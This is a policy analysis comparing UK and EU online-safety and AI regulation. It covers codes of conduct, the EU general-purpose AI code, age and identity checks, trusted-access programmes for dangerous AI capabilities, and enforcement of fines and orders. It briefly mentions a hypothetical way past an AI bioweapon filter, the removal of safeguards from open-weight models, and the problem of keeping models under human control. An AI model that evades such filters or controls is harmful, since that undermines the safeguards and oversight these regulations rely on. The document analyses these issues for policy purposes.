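The DSA has codes of conduct and guidelines, but following them doesn't guarantee that a company has complied with the DSA. The code of conduct on disinformation began in 2018 as voluntary commitments that online platforms and the advertising industry made after the Commission called for them. A stronger version followed in 2022 and became a formal code under the DSA in July 2025. Companies choose which commitments to accept.

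Twitter, now X, left the code in May 2023. In January 2025 Google told the Commission that it would not build fact-checking into its search results or YouTube. Both companies still have to assess and reduce risks to elections and public debate, and the Commission may count it against a company if it refuses to join a code without a proper explanation. But the yearly auditors also check whether a company has kept the commitments it accepted, so a company that makes more commitments gives them more chances to find fault.

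The Commission's July 2025 guidelines on protecting minors explain a duty that applies to most platforms children can use. They recommend private accounts by default, recommender systems that reduce children's exposure to harmful content, age checks for the riskiest services, and turning off features that encourage excessive use, such as autoplay. The Commission uses the guidelines as a benchmark for compliance, but it can still act against a platform that follows them. It can revise them without the parliamentary steps that an Ofcom code needs.

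### The EU's code for general-purpose AI

Thirteen independent experts led the drafting of the EU's code, including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. They started in autumn 2024 and published three drafts for comment by about 1,000 participants from companies, universities and civil society. The AI Act required the code to be ready by 2 May 2025, but the final version came out on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties it explains took effect.

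The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has chapters on transparency and copyright for all general-purpose models, and one on safety and security for those with systemic risk. Developers can rely on the code to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act until the EU adopts formal technical standards, which will give them stronger protection through a legal presumption of compliance. A developer that doesn't sign the code has the same duties under the Act but must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting them. When setting a fine, the Commission must take into account the commitments a developer made under the code.

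| Instrument | Who wrote it | If a company follows it | If a company doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom's codes | Ofcom | It counts as having met the duty | It must meet the duty in another way |
| DSA disinformation code | Companies and other signatories | This helps its case but proves nothing by itself | An unexplained refusal can count against it |
| DSA guidelines on minors | The Commission | This helps its case but proves nothing by itself | It must meet the duty in another way |
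| EU AI code | Independent experts | It can use the code to demonstrate compliance | It must show other adequate means |

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the first to sign the code, in the summer of 2025. Meta refused, citing "legal uncertainties" and measures that went beyond the AI Act. xAI had strong objections to the code as a whole and called its copyright rules an overreach, but it still signed one chapter, on safety and security.

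An AI developer gains less by refusing to sign the AI code than X gained by leaving the disinformation code. The AI Act's duties are more specific than the DSA's, and the Commission has warned that developers outside the code may receive more requests for information. The Commission promised that for the first year it would treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. That year ended in August 2026, when the Commission's enforcement powers began, so the code's protection is largely untested. The AI Office plans to review the code at least every two years.

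Most of the safety commitments set goals and let the developer choose the safeguards, but the security rules are more detailed. The developer must decide which attackers its defences should stop, including at least outside criminals and its own employees. The code lists protections for the model's weights, such as strict limits on who can access them, and lets the developer replace a listed protection with another that achieves the same purpose.

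This mixture follows the same principle as Ofcom's three kinds of measure. Computer security experts largely agree on basic precautions, so a list makes sense. Nobody has a comparable list for preventing a model from escaping human control. Smith's worry about vague duties is also less serious here, because frontier developers, unlike the volunteer who runs a small forum, have lawyers and can talk directly to the AI Office. But each developer also sets its own level of acceptable risk, which makes it hard to say that any of them has failed.

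### Safe harbours when the right measures are unknown

Suppose an AI code recommends a filter that blocks questions about growing dangerous viruses. A developer installs it, and three months later its own researchers find a way past it that works in four out of ten attempts. Under a rule like section 49, the developer would still count as compliant until the regulator changed the code. If that took as long as Ofcom's intimate-image measure, the developer could release several more capable models in the meantime. It would also have little reason to keep looking for weaknesses. If every developer had used the recommended filter, the same method might work on all of their models.

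A better safe harbour would protect a developer from fines for what it did while following the code, but not from an order to fix a problem. That would largely meet Smith's concern, because the developer would not be fined for breaking a rule it couldn't have predicted. It would also stop the developer from leaving a known danger alone. The AI Act already allows much of this. If the AI Office's evaluation of a model raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce that risk, even if the developer has signed the code.

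The law would also need to encourage developers to report failures. If a developer lost its protection as soon as it found a weakness, it would have a reason not to look for one. A developer should therefore keep its protection from fines if it reports a weakness promptly and starts fixing it, and lose that protection if it hides the weakness.

Regulators also need a faster way to change the list. An AI regulator could issue a temporary measure as soon as it has good evidence of a danger, and consult while the measure is in force. To stop hasty decisions from becoming permanent, each temporary measure could expire after six months unless the regulator publishes evidence that it works.

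## Age checks and identity checks

Ofcom's codes usually let companies choose among safeguards, but the OSA itself requires services that show pornography to use age assurance that is "highly effective" at determining whether a user is a child. This duty has applied to sites that publish their own pornography since January 2025. Since 25 July 2025, it has also applied to services where users post pornography and services that allow content promoting suicide, self-harm or eating disorders.

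### What counts as highly effective

Ofcom's *Age assurance duties under the Online Safety Act* lists seven methods that can meet the standard:

- photo-ID matching, which compares a selfie with the picture on a passport or driving licence
- facial age estimation, in which software guesses the user's age from a selfie
- open banking, in which the user lets their bank confirm that they are an adult
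- mobile-network checks, which ask whether the operator has lifted its adult-content filter from the phone
- credit card checks, since nobody under 18 can hold a credit card in the UK
- email-based estimation, which looks at where else the person has used the address, such as with a mortgage lender
- digital identity services, which let a user prove their age once and reuse the result

Ticking a box that says "I am over 18" doesn't count, and neither does a debit card, because children can have one.

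The method a company chooses must also meet four Ofcom criteria, which the law firm Bristows (2026) summarises. It must be technically accurate in laboratory tests, robust in real-world conditions, reliable enough to give similar results from similar inputs, and fair, which means avoiding bias. A face scanner could do well in the laboratory and still fail when a child holds up a photo of an adult, so Ofcom expects "liveness detection", which checks that a real person is in front of the camera. It also recommends a "challenge age", similar to the policy in shops that ask anyone who looks under 25 for ID.

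Dating apps show what happens without these precautions. Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) examined four dating services. All four scanned faces, but two had no liveness detection and several had no challenge age. About 12% of 15- to 17-year-olds online used at least one of the three biggest dating apps in both May 2025, before the new duties took effect, and December. The December figure comes from only 118 teenagers, but it gives no sign that the checks kept them out. The services have since begun to improve their checks.

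Even a good age check lets some minors through and stops some adults. Suppose a service has 1,000,000 users, 10% of them minors, and its check misses 5% of the minors and wrongly stops 8% of the adults. Then 5,000 minors get through and 72,000 adults are stopped. Most of those adults could then show a document, but if nine in ten did, 7,200 would remain locked out, including people who have no documents or won't hand them over. Raising the challenge age, the estimated age below which a user must give more proof, would let fewer minors through but stop more adults.

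Outsiders don't know the real error rates of age checks. On the pornography sites Ofcom sampled, an average of 65% of users who completed a check were classed as adults, but the figure ranged from 44% to 96% across sites. Ofcom couldn't tell how many of the rest were children and how many were adults who failed one check and passed another. Only six of the 32 services in its full sample supplied figures on successful appeals.

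### The EU's guidelines and app

The DSA sets no comparable standard. Article 28 requires platforms to protect minors but doesn't oblige them to process extra personal data to find out who is a minor. The Commission's guidelines on that duty therefore match the check to the risk. For pornography and gambling, they recommend verification based on a document or another trusted record. For medium risks, estimation can be enough. Self-declaration isn't suitable in either case. The guidelines' criteria resemble Ofcom's but add that a check should not be intrusive.

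The Commission also had a free app developed that EU countries can adapt. Users prove their age once, for example with a passport, and the app stores digital proofs that they are over 18. A website receives the proof but not the user's name or date of birth, and the body that issued the proof isn't supposed to learn where it is used. Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Spain were the first countries to test the app, and the Commission declared it technically ready in April 2026. Using the app protects privacy better than sending a passport to every site, but it can't stop a teenager from using an adult's phone.

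### Where the users went

British users completed more than 69 million age checks on the 32 services Ofcom sampled between July and December 2025, up from 3 million in the previous six months. By June 2026, 64 of the 100 most popular pornography sites in the UK had checks, compared with 41 the previous August. Another ten blocked UK visitors, which left 26 that anyone could use. But since January, sites with checks have been losing places in the top 100 to sites without them.

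Estimated daily visits to about 21,000 adult sites fell by roughly a third. The duty began across the whole UK at once, so there is no unaffected region to compare with. The traffic data also misses people who were already connected to a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country.

American states passed similar laws at different times, which lets researchers measure the laws' effects by comparing states. Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, used browsing records from a panel of about 550,000 adults to compare states before and after Pornhub blocked access there. They knew where each panel member lived, so a VPN didn't hide anyone's state. Of every 100 hours people had spent on the top adult sites, 50 were on sites that ignored the laws and stayed open. Of the other 50, people kept up 30 by using VPNs, moved 10 to the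 sites that stayed open, and gave up only 10.

In that study, a traffic counter that missed VPN users would have recorded a drop of 40 hours instead of 10. The UK's fall of a third may therefore be an overestimate. But the American figures don't transfer directly to the UK, because Pornhub blocked everyone in most of those states, while British adults could verify their age with a selfie and keep using the site. The study also had no data on minors or on private browsing.

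Another American study, *Age verification and public adaptation*, compared search trends with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of places used to estimate what would have happened without the laws. Over three months, searches for a major site that did not comply with the laws rose 48.1%, and searches for VPN services rose 23.6%.

The best British evidence on children comes from tracking software that Ofcom put on the devices of 8- to 14-year-olds, which recorded their visits between October 2025 and March 2026. In a month, 8% of the children visited a pornography site, and about half of those reached only sites with age checks. Most visits were too short to see much, with 87% lasting under 30 seconds. Five children had visited such sites both before and after the duty began. Their visits to Pornhub fell from 122 to 8, but four of the five visited more sites than before. One 14-year-old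 boy who had previously used only Pornhub later tried 25 different sites.

Five children are too few to support a general estimate, but their behaviour fits the other evidence. Age checks deter mildly curious children, but a child who keeps looking can find a site without them. Search engines make such sites easier to find. When Ofcom tested general pornography searches in May 2026, a third of Google's first-page results led to sites that neither checked ages nor blocked UK users.

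VPN use is harder to interpret. The estimated number of daily UK users rose from 1.2 million before the duty to 2.2 million, but nobody knows how many of the new users were children. In a March 2026 survey, a quarter of 11- to 17-year-olds said they had used a VPN in the past six months. Only 5% said they had used one to get around an age restriction, though some may not have wanted to admit it.

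Websites do little to stop people from using VPNs to avoid age checks. *X-rated Compliance Theater* (2026) tested 154 adult sites through VPNs, from places that don't require age checks. Only one site appeared to detect the VPNs, and two others checked every visitor's age regardless of location. Checking everyone would prevent this use of VPNs without banning them, but a site would lose visitors in countries where the law doesn't require checks.

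### Leaked documents and blocked news

In October 2025 the chat platform Discord disclosed a breach involving an outside customer-service company. Hackers may have obtained photos of about 70,000 users' government IDs, which the company held to review appeals about age. Many services in Ofcom's sample said they kept little or no personal data from checks, and several received only a pass or fail from the firm that ran them. Appeals are riskier because a person usually has to look at the document. The 72,000 adults wrongly stopped in the example above are the most likely to send one.

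Checks have also blocked lawful news. *Unintended consequences of the Online Safety Act for lawful participation*, Irandoost and Parry's evidence to the House of Lords, cites cases that BBC Verify found in the first week. X restricted a video of a man searching through rubble in Gaza for his family, although it showed no bodies or graphic images. It also restricted footage of a drone being destroyed over Ukraine, where nobody was hurt, and a speech in Parliament about grooming gangs, although anyone could watch the speech on Parliament's website. X removed the warning from the Gaza video after the BBC contacted it.

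These examples don't show how common the problem is. But platforms have an incentive to restrict too much, because they can be fined for showing harmful material to children, while a user who can't see a news video may give up. Irandoost and Parry suggest that large services publish how many complaints about such restrictions they uphold and how long they take to handle them. This would be an easy way to find out how common the problem is, and platforms already report similar figures under the DSA.

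Besides the risk of leaks, privacy campaigners object to what governments may do to enforce age checks. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) warns that governments may try to ban VPNs or Tor, a network for anonymous browsing, or restrict open-source software. That would harm people who use these tools for work or to read safely. Supporters of age checks reply that data protection law still applies, that companies can delete images at once, and that an app like the EU's reveals almost nothing. These are good answers to the worry about data, but they don't justify banning VPNs, which would affect millions of adults to stop what seems to be a small share of children from avoiding the checks.

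### Pornhub and the under-16 ban

Checking age once on a user's phone and letting websites rely on the result can reduce the number of copies of people's documents. In May 2026 Pornhub began doing this for some UK users, using signals from Apple and other companies that a user had already passed a check. In September Ofcom (2026) opened an investigation into Aylo, the company behind Pornhub. According to InternetUA's *У Британії розпочали розслідування щодо Pornhub через перевірку віку* (2026), Ofcom is concerned that Aylo may not have tested the new system enough before launch. It is also examining whether Aylo properly assessed the risk of children accessing the site.

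Apple's checks are outside the investigation, because the OSA holds the website responsible wherever the check takes place. That gives Aylo a reason to test what it receives, but Aylo can't inspect how Apple decided a user was an adult. If phone-based checks become common, the law will probably need to place some duties on the company that runs them too. In September the government promised a law requiring protections for children on devices, mainly to stop them from taking, sharing or viewing nude images, according to Hansard's *Online Safety* (2026).

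In June 2026 the UK government announced a ban on social media for under-16s, which will be a much larger test of age checks. The government expects the ban to take effect in spring 2027. A wider group of services will have to stop under-16s from livestreaming or talking to strangers.

Ofcom has identified four methods that could be highly effective for checking that users are at least 16: photo ID, digital ID, banking checks and facial age estimation (Telecompaper, *Ofcom recommends photo ID needed for social media age checks*). Credit card checks would not work for 16-year-olds, because they can't have a credit card. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UK social media ban* that many adults will also have to prove their age.

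Many teenagers will also need a second check after a face scan. If a platform sets a challenge age of 20, a 17-year-old who looks 17 will have to show further proof, probably photo ID. About 150,000 people aged 16 and 17 have neither a passport nor a driving licence, according to *Ofcom names four age checks for UK under-16 ban* (2026). The government should make sure they can get free proof of age before the ban begins, or it will exclude teenagers who are legally old enough.

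Ofcom left out age inference, in which a platform guesses a user's age from their activity. Four of the nine social media services Ofcom examined use this method. Ofcom compared how many users these services treated as children with its own estimates of how many children used them. Some companies' figures were consistently lower, which suggests they may have missed many children, although the two sets of figures counted users differently. Griffiths (2026) wrote for Ofcom, in *Letter from Oliver Griffiths to Ollie Ilott*, that evidence from Australia, which already has an under-16 ban, did not yet show that inference works well enough. Ofcom also plans to study where children go instead during the ban's first year.

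### Age limits in chatbots

AI companies have nevertheless started to use age inference. In January 2026 OpenAI introduced a system in ChatGPT that predicts whether a user is under 18 from signals such as the age of the account and the times of day it is active. Users who seem to be minors get a version with stricter limits on topics such as violence and sexual role play. Adults whom the system mistakes for minors can verify their age with a selfie. Anthropic requires users of its Claude chatbot to be at least 18 and looks for signs in conversations that a user is younger. Character.AI, which offers conversations with invented characters, barred under-18s from open-ended chats in November 2025.

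Inference systems need to observe a child's activity for a while before they can recognise that the user is a child. Ofcom says social media services must protect every user they haven't established to be an adult, including those the model hasn't assessed yet. Chatbots should follow the same rule. OpenAI says it uses the safer version when it isn't confident about someone's age. This makes a wrong guess less serious, because an adult mistaken for a child loses some features for a while but can still use the chatbot.

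The privacy problem is worse for chatbots than for pornography sites, however. People tell chatbots about their health, relationships and politics, and a system that estimates age from their conversations has to process all of it. Proof of age from an app like the EU's would reveal much less. Developers could let adults who object to profiling use such an app instead.

The law is less developed than company practice. In the UK, the duty to check ages covers some generative AI tools that publish pornography, according to Ofcom's *Age assurance and children's access*. The EU AI Act bans systems that exploit age-related vulnerabilities in ways likely to cause significant harm, but it sets no minimum age for chatbots. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to remind minors every three hours to take a break and to take steps to keep sexual content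 from them. But these duties apply only when the operator knows that the user is a minor, so a company that never checks ages has fewer duties. It is better to assume, as the UK does, that a user may be a child until shown otherwise.

### Identity checks for dangerous capabilities

Some AI abilities are dangerous whatever the user's age. A model that finds security flaws helps both engineers trying to fix them and criminals trying to exploit them, and their requests can look identical. Developers have responded with trusted-access programmes, which reserve the riskiest abilities for people or organisations they have vetted.

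OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. Individuals can verify their identity, and companies can request access for a whole team. Verified users get fewer refusals on security work, but they still may not use the model to steal data or attack systems without permission. In April Anthropic limited its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected organisations, most of which build or maintain important software. The EU's AI code mentions restricting a model to vetted users as a possible safeguard but doesn't require it.

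Malicious users are much rarer than minors, so even an accurate check for them can flag mostly innocent people. Suppose 100 of 1,000,000 users are malicious, and a screening system detects 95% of them with a false alarm rate of 1%. It catches 95 and wrongly flags 9,999 others. Fewer than one in 100 of the people it flags are malicious, even though it makes far fewer false alarms than the age check did. For half of them to be malicious, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,000.

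A developer can get a better result by checking only the people who ask for the dangerous ability. Suppose 10,000 users apply for advanced hacking tools, including all 100 malicious ones. The same system would still catch 95 of the malicious users but wrongly flag only 99 others.

| | Age check on all users | Screening of all users | Screening of applicants only |
|---|---|---|---|
| People checked | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
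| Minors or malicious users | 100,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Correctly stopped | 95,000 | 95 | 95 |
| Missed | 5,000 | 5 | 5 |
| Others wrongly stopped | 72,000 | 9,999 | 99 |
| Share of those stopped who should be | 57% | 0.9% | 49% |

The best argument for trusted access is that it leaves far fewer people to review. Reviewing 194 flagged applicants by hand is easy, while reviewing 10,094 users at half an hour each would take about 5,000 hours. Reviewers would also know better what to look for, since an applicant can name an employer or describe a project.

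The five malicious users who get past an identity check matter much more than the 5,000 minors who get past an age check. An age check that keeps out 95% of children achieves most of its purpose. But if one of the five malicious users can use a model to shut down a hospital network, an identity check that stops the other 95 still fails to prevent serious harm.

The real number could also be higher than five, because determined users keep trying. If a check catches each false identity 95% of the time, someone who tries ten has about a 40% chance of getting at least one through, assuming the attempts are independent (1 − 0.95^10). A criminal group can buy stolen documents or take over a verified engineer's account, which few teenagers looking for pornography would do.

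Identity checks also don't measure intent. A passport shows whether someone is at least 18, but not what they plan to do with a hacking tool. A real security engineer with a clean record can pass the check and then misuse the model, so developers need to keep monitoring what verified users do. The check still helps because it deters people who don't want to be traced, makes bans harder to evade and gives investigators a name.

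These checks don't work for open-weight models, which anyone can download. A user can run a copy on their own computer without an account or a check, and can often remove the safeguards. A website could ask for identification before a download, but anyone who passed could share the file. In the American pornography study, half of the hours were spent on sites that ignored the law, and a capable open-weight model would give attackers a similar way to avoid checks. Trusted access can still help if defenders use the extra time to fix flaws before such a model appears. For the most dangerous abilities, whether to release the weights at all is the most important decision.

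Trusted access also raises a privacy problem that the EU app can't solve. An age check needs only a yes or no, so the website never has to learn who the user is. But a check meant to deter criminals has to make users traceable, so someone must keep a record of their identities. Security researchers have reason to worry about such records, because a stolen list of their names and their conversations about unpatched flaws would be very useful to a hostile government.

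The developer could reduce the danger by having a separate company hold the identity records and by using a code name for each user in its own logs. Investigators would need a court order or evidence of serious misuse to match a code name to a person. Independent researchers also need a way to qualify without working for a large employer, and a right to appeal if the developer rejects them. Otherwise the checks would keep out some of the people who find and report flaws, while a well-funded attacker could still buy access.

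## Investigations, fines and orders to stop

A company that skimps on its risk assessment or leaves out age checks saves money until a regulator acts. Whether it still saves money after that depends on how long the case takes, how large the fine is and whether the regulator can collect it. The Commission has fined big companies that it can easily find, but each case took between 19 and 28 months. Ofcom has issued many more fines, mostly to small foreign sites, and has collected almost none of the money.

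### AliExpress, from first question to fine

AliExpress, a Chinese online marketplace owned by Alibaba, has nearly 200 million users in the EU, according to DW (2026). The Commission began by sending AliExpress formal requests for information in November 2023 and January 2024. On 14 March 2024 the Commission opened formal proceedings, which means it suspected a breach and would investigate in depth. The case covered many duties, including assessing risks, tracing sellers and giving researchers access to data.

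On 18 June 2025 the Commission accepted commitments from AliExpress and made them binding. They covered most of the issues in the case, including how users report illegal products, but not how AliExpress assessed and reduced the risk of illegal products, so the Commission issued preliminary findings on that issue the same day. AliExpress could then examine the Commission's file and reply in writing, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts commitments offered by AliExpress under the Digital Services Act*.

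The decision came 13 months later, on 20 July 2026, with a fine of €550 million. CDE Almería's *La Comisión multa a AliExpress con 550 millones de euros*, which reproduces the Commission's press release, lists the faults. AliExpress judged its moderation by a single figure that did not show how well it kept illegal products from appearing or coming back. In its own tests, the Commission found that the site had recommended or advertised many illegal products before removing them. Some stayed online for weeks after AliExpress detected them. Sellers avoided stricter checks by listing products in the wrong category, and shops that AliExpress had sanctioned kept trading.

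The Commission based the fine on the nature of the breach, the number of EU users affected and how long the breach lasted. It also counted the newness of the DSA in AliExpress's favour, a consideration that will carry less weight each year. The fine was about $629 million, less than half a percent of Alibaba's yearly revenue of roughly $140 billion. The legal maximum is 6%.

After the fine, AliExpress still had to submit, by 20 October, a plan for fixing the faults. The Board of national regulators then has a month to give its opinion, and the Commission has another month to decide on the plan and set a deadline for carrying it out. If everyone uses the full time, AliExpress will have an approved plan around 20 December 2026, 33 months after the Commission opened the case, and the changes will come later.

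### The first three DSA fines

AliExpress was the third platform to receive a fine under the DSA, as Stan (2026), in *AliExpress fine*, notes.

| Company | Case opened | Decision | Months | Fine | Reason | Company's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 18 December 2023 | 5 December 2025 | 24 | €120 million | Misleading "verified" badges, a poor advertising archive, obstruction of researchers | Asked the General Court to annul the decision |
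| Temu | 31 October 2024 | 28 May 2026 | 19 | €200 million | Inadequate risk assessment | Called the fine disproportionate |
| AliExpress | 14 March 2024 | 20 July 2026 | 28 | €550 million | Inadequate risk assessment and weak safeguards against illegal products | Called the fine disproportionate and said it would appeal |

It is unclear whether any of the three has paid. A company that challenges an EU fine in court can usually give a bank guarantee instead of paying while the case is pending, so an unpaid fine doesn't necessarily mean the company is defying the Commission. AliExpress complained that the Commission had ignored improvements the company had already made (Chávarri, 2026, *La Comisión Europea multa con 550 millones a AliExpress*). That complaint has some force if the improvements came before June 2025, because the Commission counted the breach as lasting at least until then,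 but later improvements would not excuse the earlier breach.

X's case shows how slowly a fine leads to changes. EU Reporter's *Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* explains that anyone could buy X's blue checkmark without X meaningfully checking who was behind the account. The Commission's decision gave X 60 working days to say what it would do about the checkmark and 90 to deal with its advertising archive and researchers' access, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*.

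In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to fix its advertisement archive and researchers' access to data. X promised better search tools and more information about each advertisement. It also promised to process researchers' applications faster, give them public data for free and stop banning them from collecting it automatically in its terms of service. According to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), X has six months to make these changes and must then submit an outside audit. The national regulators' Board had called the plan insufficient, mainly because of its audit measures, and the Commission responded by clarifying several points rather than rejecting the plan. If X meets the deadline, researchers will get the access the Act requires about 37 months after the Commission opened the case.

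X is also asking the General Court to annul the decision, and in September 2026 the US Justice Department applied to support X in the case (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). X is still bound by its plan during the lawsuit, because a decision challenged in the EU courts stays in force unless a judge suspends it.

Temu's plan, which the Commission accepted in October, has five measures. The company has four months to produce an interim assessment, according to The Brussels Times. The November findings on its safeguards could lead to a second fine.

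Delay also makes fines less of a deterrent. If proper moderation would cost a marketplace €20 million a month, putting it off for the 28 months that AliExpress's case took would save €560 million, slightly more than AliExpress's fine. Daily penalties could exceed these savings. For a company with a yearly turnover of €10 billion, the maximum of 5% of average daily turnover comes to about €1.4 million a day, or €41 million a month, twice what the company would save by waiting. But the Commission can impose daily penalties only on a company that ignores a decision, a binding commitment or a similar order, so they don't penalise delay in the two years before that.

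### Cases that ended without a fine

Commitments can be quicker, and they often produce a change that users notice. On 30 November, CNA's *Meta avoids EU fine after pledge to make reporting illicit posts easier* (2026) reported that Facebook and Instagram users would no longer need up to 20 clicks to report illegal content. The European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* adds that the deal covers users' complaints about moderation decisions. Three days later, the Commission issued its preliminary findings on Meta's scam advertisements. As with AliExpress, it settled the part of the case that had a clear technical fix and continued with the harder part.

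The fastest case concerned TikTok Lite, a version of the app that TikTok launched in France and Spain in April 2024. It rewarded users for watching videos with points they could exchange for vouchers. The Commission feared that this would make the app addictive, especially for children. On 22 April it opened proceedings and announced that it intended to suspend the rewards. The DSA allows such interim measures when users could suffer serious damage before the case ends. TikTok suspended the rewards two days later. In August its promise never to bring them back in the EU became binding, 105 days after the case began.

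TikTok had little to lose, since the feature was only a few weeks old. A company would fight much harder for a product that brings in most of its revenue. Still, the case suggests that a credible threat to stop a product now can achieve more than a larger fine in two years. But when the Commission settles, it never formally decides whether the company broke the law, so other companies learn less about what the law requires.

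### Why Ofcom's fines go unpaid

An Ofcom case has similar stages. Ofcom opens an investigation, sends the company a provisional notice if it thinks there is a breach, considers the company's reply, and then issues a final decision that can include a fine and an order to take specific steps.

By 6 October 2026 Ofcom had issued 31 fines against 11 providers, totalling more than £7 million. Two providers had paid a combined £135,000, under 2% of that total. Oliver Griffiths, who runs Ofcom's online safety group, gave these figures to a House of Lords committee in a letter headed *Online Safety Act*.

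Griffiths explained that Ofcom had aimed much of its early enforcement at small services that posed specific risks, most of them based abroad. If a company has assets in the UK, Ofcom can get a court judgment and send bailiffs to seize them. If it doesn't, Ofcom may have to find the owners and their property abroad, serve legal papers, and persuade a foreign court to recognise a British judgment. Some providers have deliberately incorporated in places where the company register reveals very little. Ofcom has started debt recovery against every provider that missed its deadline, but chasing a small fine across several countries could easily cost more than the fine.

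A site may start to comply while its fine is still unpaid. In September Ofcom (2026) fined the provider of a pornographic site £700,000 for having no age checks, and another £30,000 for ignoring an information request. The site added age checks as Ofcom fined it. By October, Ofcom had collected less than a fifth of that total from all its fines, but the age checks matter more to British children than the money does. It is hard to tell from one case whether the fine caused the change. The provider may have worried more about losing its British visitors, since a site that stays in breach risks a court order to block it.

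Griffiths expects large companies to be more likely to pay, because they usually have UK assets that Ofcom can pursue. This is reasonable, but the fines so far have hardly tested it. Ofcom opened its first OSA investigation of Meta on the day he wrote the letter. Large companies can also afford to go to court, and Meta has already challenged the revenue formula that determines its maximum fine. Ofcom will probably collect its fines from large companies, but it may have to wait for the courts.

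Ofcom has also tried an alternative to fines with X, which agreed to report every quarter on how it handles users' reports of suspected hate and terror content. X's first report showed that it was reviewing such content faster, but Ofcom was still concerned about how effectively X removed illegal content, according to Telecompaper's *Ofcom updates on X content monitoring and Grok investigation*.

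The gap between those two results is a good reason to measure more than speed. X could review every report within an hour and still leave a terrorist video online because the reviewer made the wrong decision. Ofcom could ask X for a random sample of the posts it reviewed and have independent experts judge them again. If the experts thought X should have removed 200 of 1,000 sampled posts, and X had removed only 140 of those, it would have missed 30%. Repeating this every quarter would show whether X was improving without a new investigation each time, though Ofcom would still have to open one if the figures stayed bad.

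### Cutting a service off

If a company ignores a fine, Ofcom can ask a court for business disruption measures. The court can order other businesses, such as payment companies, advertising networks and search engines, to stop serving the company's site. It can also order internet providers or app stores to block access to the site. These orders work even if the owner is anonymous and has no British assets, because they apply to companies that Ofcom can reach.

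Court orders are slow because Ofcom must convince the court that the breach is still going on. Suppose a site without age checks ignores a £500,000 fine, then blocks UK visitors shortly before the court hearing. Ofcom can't get the order because the breach has stopped, and the unpaid fine alone isn't grounds for one. If the site lifts its block a month later, Ofcom has to begin the court process again.

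Interim orders, which are meant for urgent cases, don't help much. To get one, Ofcom has to show that the company is likely to be in breach and that the harm is too serious to wait for the end of the investigation. Griffiths wrote that, in practice, proving a likely breach takes about as much evidence as getting a full order.

His letter suggested five changes that the committee could consider:

- allow orders against a site that has stopped breaking the rules but could easily start again
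- allow orders against a provider solely because it hasn't paid a fine
- let Ofcom seek an interim order when it has grounds to suspect a breach, the matter is urgent and there is a risk of serious harm to the public interest
- make clear that an order can extend to copies of a blocked site without another hearing
- give Ofcom a new power to require a provider to take urgent interim action itself

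The change on copied sites is the easiest to defend. British courts already grant such orders against sites that pirate films and football matches, and without them an owner can defeat a block by buying a new web address. Orders for unpaid fines are harder to defend, because blocking a forum that has fixed its faults but still owes money would punish thousands of lawful users for the owner's debt. Parliament could limit this power to cutting off payments and advertising, which would hurt the owner without blocking users' access.

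The urgent power would differ from the others because Ofcom would use it without first going to court, and it would apply to the provider. A foreign site that ignores fines would probably ignore this order too. The power would be mainly useful against large companies, which have staff and assets in the UK and a reputation to protect. Ofcom could, for example, tell a social network to switch off a new feature for children while it checks the risk assessment. But Ofcom could also restrict a lot of lawful speech on weak evidence. Griffiths acknowledged that the power would need limits and safeguards. A short expiry date and a quick right of appeal would be a sensible start.

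### The penalties for AI developers

The AI Act's procedure for frontier models resembles the DSA's. The Commission can ask a developer to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. These are "requests" under Article 93, but the Commission can fine a developer that doesn't comply. The AI Office may first start a "structured dialogue" with the developer, and if the developer offers adequate commitments, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer preliminary findings and let it reply.

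If the Commission had opened a case on 2 August 2026, the first day it could enforce these rules, and worked as fast as it did against Temu, it would reach a decision in March 2028. By then the developer would probably have replaced the model under investigation several times. The AI Office will therefore depend much more on requests and commitments than on fines, and the TikTok Lite case is a better example for it to follow than the AliExpress case.

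Fines on frontier developers should be easier to collect than Ofcom's have been. There are few such developers, most are rich, and their locations are well known. Those that sell to European businesses also have contracts and often offices in the EU. But a foreign developer that publishes an open-weight model and has no European business could ignore a fine as easily as a small pornographic site does, and withdrawing the model from the market would not remove the copies people had already downloaded.

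The larger problem is that a fine after a catastrophe can't undo the harm, and the company might not survive to pay it. It also deters less than its size suggests. A developer with $10 billion in yearly revenue could face a fine of up to $300 million under the AI Act. If skipping a safety test adds a one in 1,000 chance of a disaster that costs $1 trillion, the expected cost to society is $1 billion. But if the Commission fined the developer only after a disaster, the expected fine would be at most $300,000, which may be less than the cost of the test.

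If the Commission instead fined the developer for skipping the test, and had a 50% chance of noticing, the expected fine would be up to $150 million. So an AI regulator should fine companies for failures it can detect early, such as missing tests, late incident reports and refusals to give access. The Commission set a useful precedent when it fined Temu under the DSA, because it treated a bad risk assessment as a breach in itself.

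California's SB 53 also punishes early failures. The Attorney General can seek a penalty if a large developer fails to publish a required document, makes a false statement about catastrophic risk, doesn't report an incident or breaks its own safety framework. But the maximum is $1 million per violation, so with the same even chance of detection, the expected penalty is at most $500,000. A developer could lose more than that by delaying a release for a few days. The law may still work because breaking its own rules would embarrass a company and put off customers and investors, but the penalty alone is unlikely to change a decision about a major model.

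### Power to block training

SB 53 doesn't let California stop a model, and the AI Act lets regulators restrict, withdraw or recall models that are on the market. Neither law clearly lets a regulator halt a training run on the grounds that the resulting model might be too dangerous to have, even inside the company.

An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have gone further. It would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and required them to be able to shut a model down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it could give the public a false sense of security.

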